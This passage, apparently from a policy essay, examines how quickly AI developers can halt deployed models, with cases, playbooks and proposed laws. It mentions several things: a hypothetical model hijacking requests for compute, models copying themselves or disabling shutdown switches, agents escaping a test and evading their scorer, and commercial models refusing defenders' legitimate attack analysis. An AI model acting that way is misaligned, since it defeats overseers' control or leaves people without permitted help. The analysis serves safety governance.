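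Spread is the least certain stage. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) lists the AWS notice under only one region, northern Virginia, although Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access in every region. The notice appeared 33 minutes before Willison's first error, so AWS and Anthropic were probably working at the same time, and AWS may have added no delay. Nobody has published the minute at which Bedrock stopped serving the model. Notices from companies further down the chain are little help. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) reports that Netlify marked its Fable 5 incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back.

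### Why a few hours may be realistic

Companies base notice periods on how long they think customers need to test a replacement and change their code, so these periods are almost no guide to how fast engineers can withdraw a model. AWS had promised customers a year with Fable 5 but withdrew it after three days.

Fable 5 is the best evidence that a developer can act within hours, because Anthropic complied in four and a half hours even though it thought the order was wrong and its staff had to work out on a Friday night how to carry it out. Anthropic wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A company that had drafted its notices and agreed a procedure with its cloud partners in advance might have saved most of that time.

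The engineering for an emergency halt looks manageable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" so long as they run only in data centres. On 23 June, an outage stopped most Claude models in Anthropic's app, coding tool and API for about an hour, according to 9to5Google (2026). Only Claude for Government kept working. The outage suggests that most of Anthropic's services share a component whose failure stops them together. A company could build a shutdown switch into such a component.

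Cloud partners have also begun to write special terms for the most capable models. Google Cloud's safety addendum includes "consent-and-revocation procedures" for designated models. These include Claude Mythos, Fable, and Opus from version 4.7 onwards, according to *Beyond Training*. If revocation means cutting off customers, as it seems to, Google has agreed in advance how to withdraw the models a government would be most likely to stop.

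If people cause most of the delay, preparation should be able to remove much of it. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical emergency. At 1 a.m. a model starts giving some customers answers unrelated to their questions. Once complaints pass a preset limit of 3%, the system cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security staff have worked out that someone is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults a written playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. It turns out that the model itself was diverting other users' requests to gain computing power for its own task.

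In that story, the company gets from the first symptoms to a decision in four hours because it had settled beforehand who could decide and what sign would trigger the decision. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one training run in September, which suggests that real staff may not follow the playbook so smoothly.

### What no case has tested

In all of these cases the operator obeyed in the end, the model did nothing to prevent the stop, and customers had alternatives. Anthropic came closest to refusing. It resisted officials' requests for hours and complied when they sent a letter threatening criminal penalties. A company that doubted the danger and expected to win in court might keep serving a model over the weekend.

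No large developer is known to have deliberately stopped all of its models at once. Anthropic and AWS both told customers in June that every other Claude model was still available. But a developer's models often share training data and methods, so a flaw in the newest may also exist in older ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical emergency, the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it has tested them for the same behaviour. The June outage resembled that situation, but it lasted an hour on a Tuesday morning. If a halt lasted more than a day or two, customers would move to rival developers, who might not have enough spare chips to serve them.

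A halt would also fail to stop a model whose weights had been stolen, since the thief could run it on other computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracking an escaped system by its internet address, and using watermarks or text detection to recognise its output. These methods might find a copy, but somebody would then have to persuade or force the owner of the computers to switch it off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the main defences against an escaped model among its open questions.

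Agents are even harder to halt. An agent that relies on a hosted model must send a request before each new step, so refusing requests stops it from planning anything further. But whatever it has already set going continues, such as a program running on another company's server or the use of a password it has passed on. An abrupt halt can also do damage. Perez compares it with stopping a process plant, where shutting down too suddenly can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff must follow a sequence. A company whose agents were halfway through moving money or reconfiguring a network might need a sequence too, and would have to write it before the emergency. The Fable 5 shutdown is a fair guide to how long it would take to halt a chatbot that gives dangerous answers, but a poor one for agents at work in other people's systems.

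The models in these cases also did nothing to resist withdrawal. Semafor, reporting on a proposed American shutdown law, warned that capable models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people had already caught models trying all three. Perez cites experiments in which some models resisted shutdown, but goes somewhat further than the evidence in treating the July attack as proof that such behaviour has left the laboratory. The July agents escaped from a test environment and tried to evade the program that scored them, which is different from resisting an attempt to turn them off. An ordinary chatbot has no obvious way to make a gateway accept its requests. The danger is greater when a developer lets a model write or run the software on its own servers, because the model might then be able to reach the controls.

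A partner could refuse as well, especially without a government order like the one behind Anthropic's request to AWS. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers require any partner holding a model's weights to comply when the developer decides to restrict the model. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI have done so.

### Proposals for emergency response

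When O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Deployment Corrections*, they could find very little public work on what a developer should do after releasing a dangerous model. The paper groups the possible responses into five classes. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down, and can combine these responses. Companies have since used most of this range. xAI removed a feature when it turned off Grok's public replies, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before rolling the model back. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June were on what the paper calls an allowlist, a list of approved users who keep access when others lose it.

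The obstacles they foresaw still apply. Monitoring produces more data than staff can read, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alerts. Automated systems can fail faster than anyone can react. In 2012, a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and a two-day detection stage would be far too slow to prevent such a loss. Developers also fear losing customers to competitors who keep selling, and may face legal claims if their contracts don't let them withdraw a model. The Fable 5 case adds another obstacle: the developer and the authorities may disagree about the evidence.

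Later work has mostly repeated the call for preparation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted the same range of responses, and added that developers need thresholds for using them and continuous logs of what their models do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that companies had revoked or restricted access to models only for comparatively minor incidents. It recommended regular simulations so that staff remember what to do, and reviews that don't assign blame, so that people near the fault speak more honestly. In July 2026, a month after Anthropic and the Commerce Department had spent an entire Friday improvising, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It asked for tested playbooks that cover developers, the businesses that use their models,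 and regulators.

Perez treats stopping a system as an institutional problem. Anyone designing a stop has to settle what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest example is an escalator near Boston, where a man fell in February 2026 and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man died ten days later. OpenAI's testers did speak up, but nobody had given their impressions enough weight to stop the launch.

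Perez also analysed about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, using two language models from rival companies to classify them. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. Few of these incidents resemble a developer withdrawing a major model, and language models classified them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI or Anthropic could act. They are consistent with the timings from April and June, when the human steps took longer than the automated ones.

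### Who may order a withdrawal

Perez surveyed forty laws, frameworks and other rules for AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies who coordinates the stop, what the company must preserve and when it may restart. In the United States, that left export controls as the remaining option. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it.

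The European Commission has a more direct power. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". Although the article says "request", Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require these measures, with withdrawal and recall as the most extreme. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

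Article 93 looks better suited to a long dispute than to an emergency. It has no emergency procedure and sets no deadline by which a model must be shut off. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, though it doesn't have to. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A withdrawal would be easier to confine than the American order was, because it would concern the European market, and a company can sort customers by location more easily than by nationality.

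California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A company could have met that requirement and still hesitated to shut a model down.

Representatives Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these steps after a "covered incident". In a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, a supporter argued that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

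The bill would apply only to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, and government auditors would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. Under that timetable Anthropic, which waited until 30 June, would have had an answer by 19 June. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a company that lost its appeal would have to go to court.

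The bill would still not have authorised the June order. It defines a covered incident as one in which a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escapes control, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Amazon's researchers had found a way round some safeguards, which does not meet any of these criteria. Even the July attack on Hugging Face may not qualify, because it began in a test and the bill excludes what happens in structured testing, though lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out. The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not when researchers discover a danger that no one has yet exploited.

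Developers could fill the gap with their own rules, but Perez finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's responsible AI standard, don't provide for halting a model that is already running. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, under which the company may roll a model back or end its availability if serious misuse emerges. Full removal from the market "can be considered" as a last resort, which leaves the decision to be made during the emergency. The reviewers objected that the framework doesn't define what would trigger these steps or how the company would carry them out.

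### What a false alarm costs

A decision to halt a model rests on uncertain evidence. Suppose that a halt costs customers C, and that leaving the model running for the same period would do harm H if the danger is real. If the chance that it's real is p, halting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C / H. As an invented example, let H be 100. If few people depend on the model and C is 1, the chance of danger must exceed 1% to justify a halt. If hospitals and banks have built the model into their work and C is 20, the chance must exceed 20%. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, so dependence on a model lengthens detection and decision, which took up most of the time in April 2025 and June 2026.

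Every quick withdrawal so far has involved a recent release. O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Fable 5 also lasted three days, and OpenAI reversed the flattering update within five. Few customers had come to rely on any of them. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year, it began to reverse the decision the next day.

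A halt would also harm some of the people it is supposed to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the models refused because their safeguards treated the attack code in the requests as offensive. The team finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The commercial models refused only particular requests, but a full halt during an attack would also leave defenders without their help, and many defenders have no model of their own to use instead.

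TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that shutdown orders raise concerns about business continuity. There are ways to reduce the disruption. The Kill Switch bill would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, along with measures such as moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing refunds beforehand and writing exceptions into service contracts, so that a company isn't pushed to restore a dangerous model to meet an uptime guarantee. They also suggest letting essential users keep access, but in one of their scenarios the company rejects this because attackers could take over the trusted accounts.

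A mistaken halt can also delay the response to the next emergency. In June Anthropic argued with officials for hours, but it complied that evening once it had the order in writing. It then lost a model for 19 days over what it considered a minor flaw, so next time it or another developer may go to court before switching anything off.
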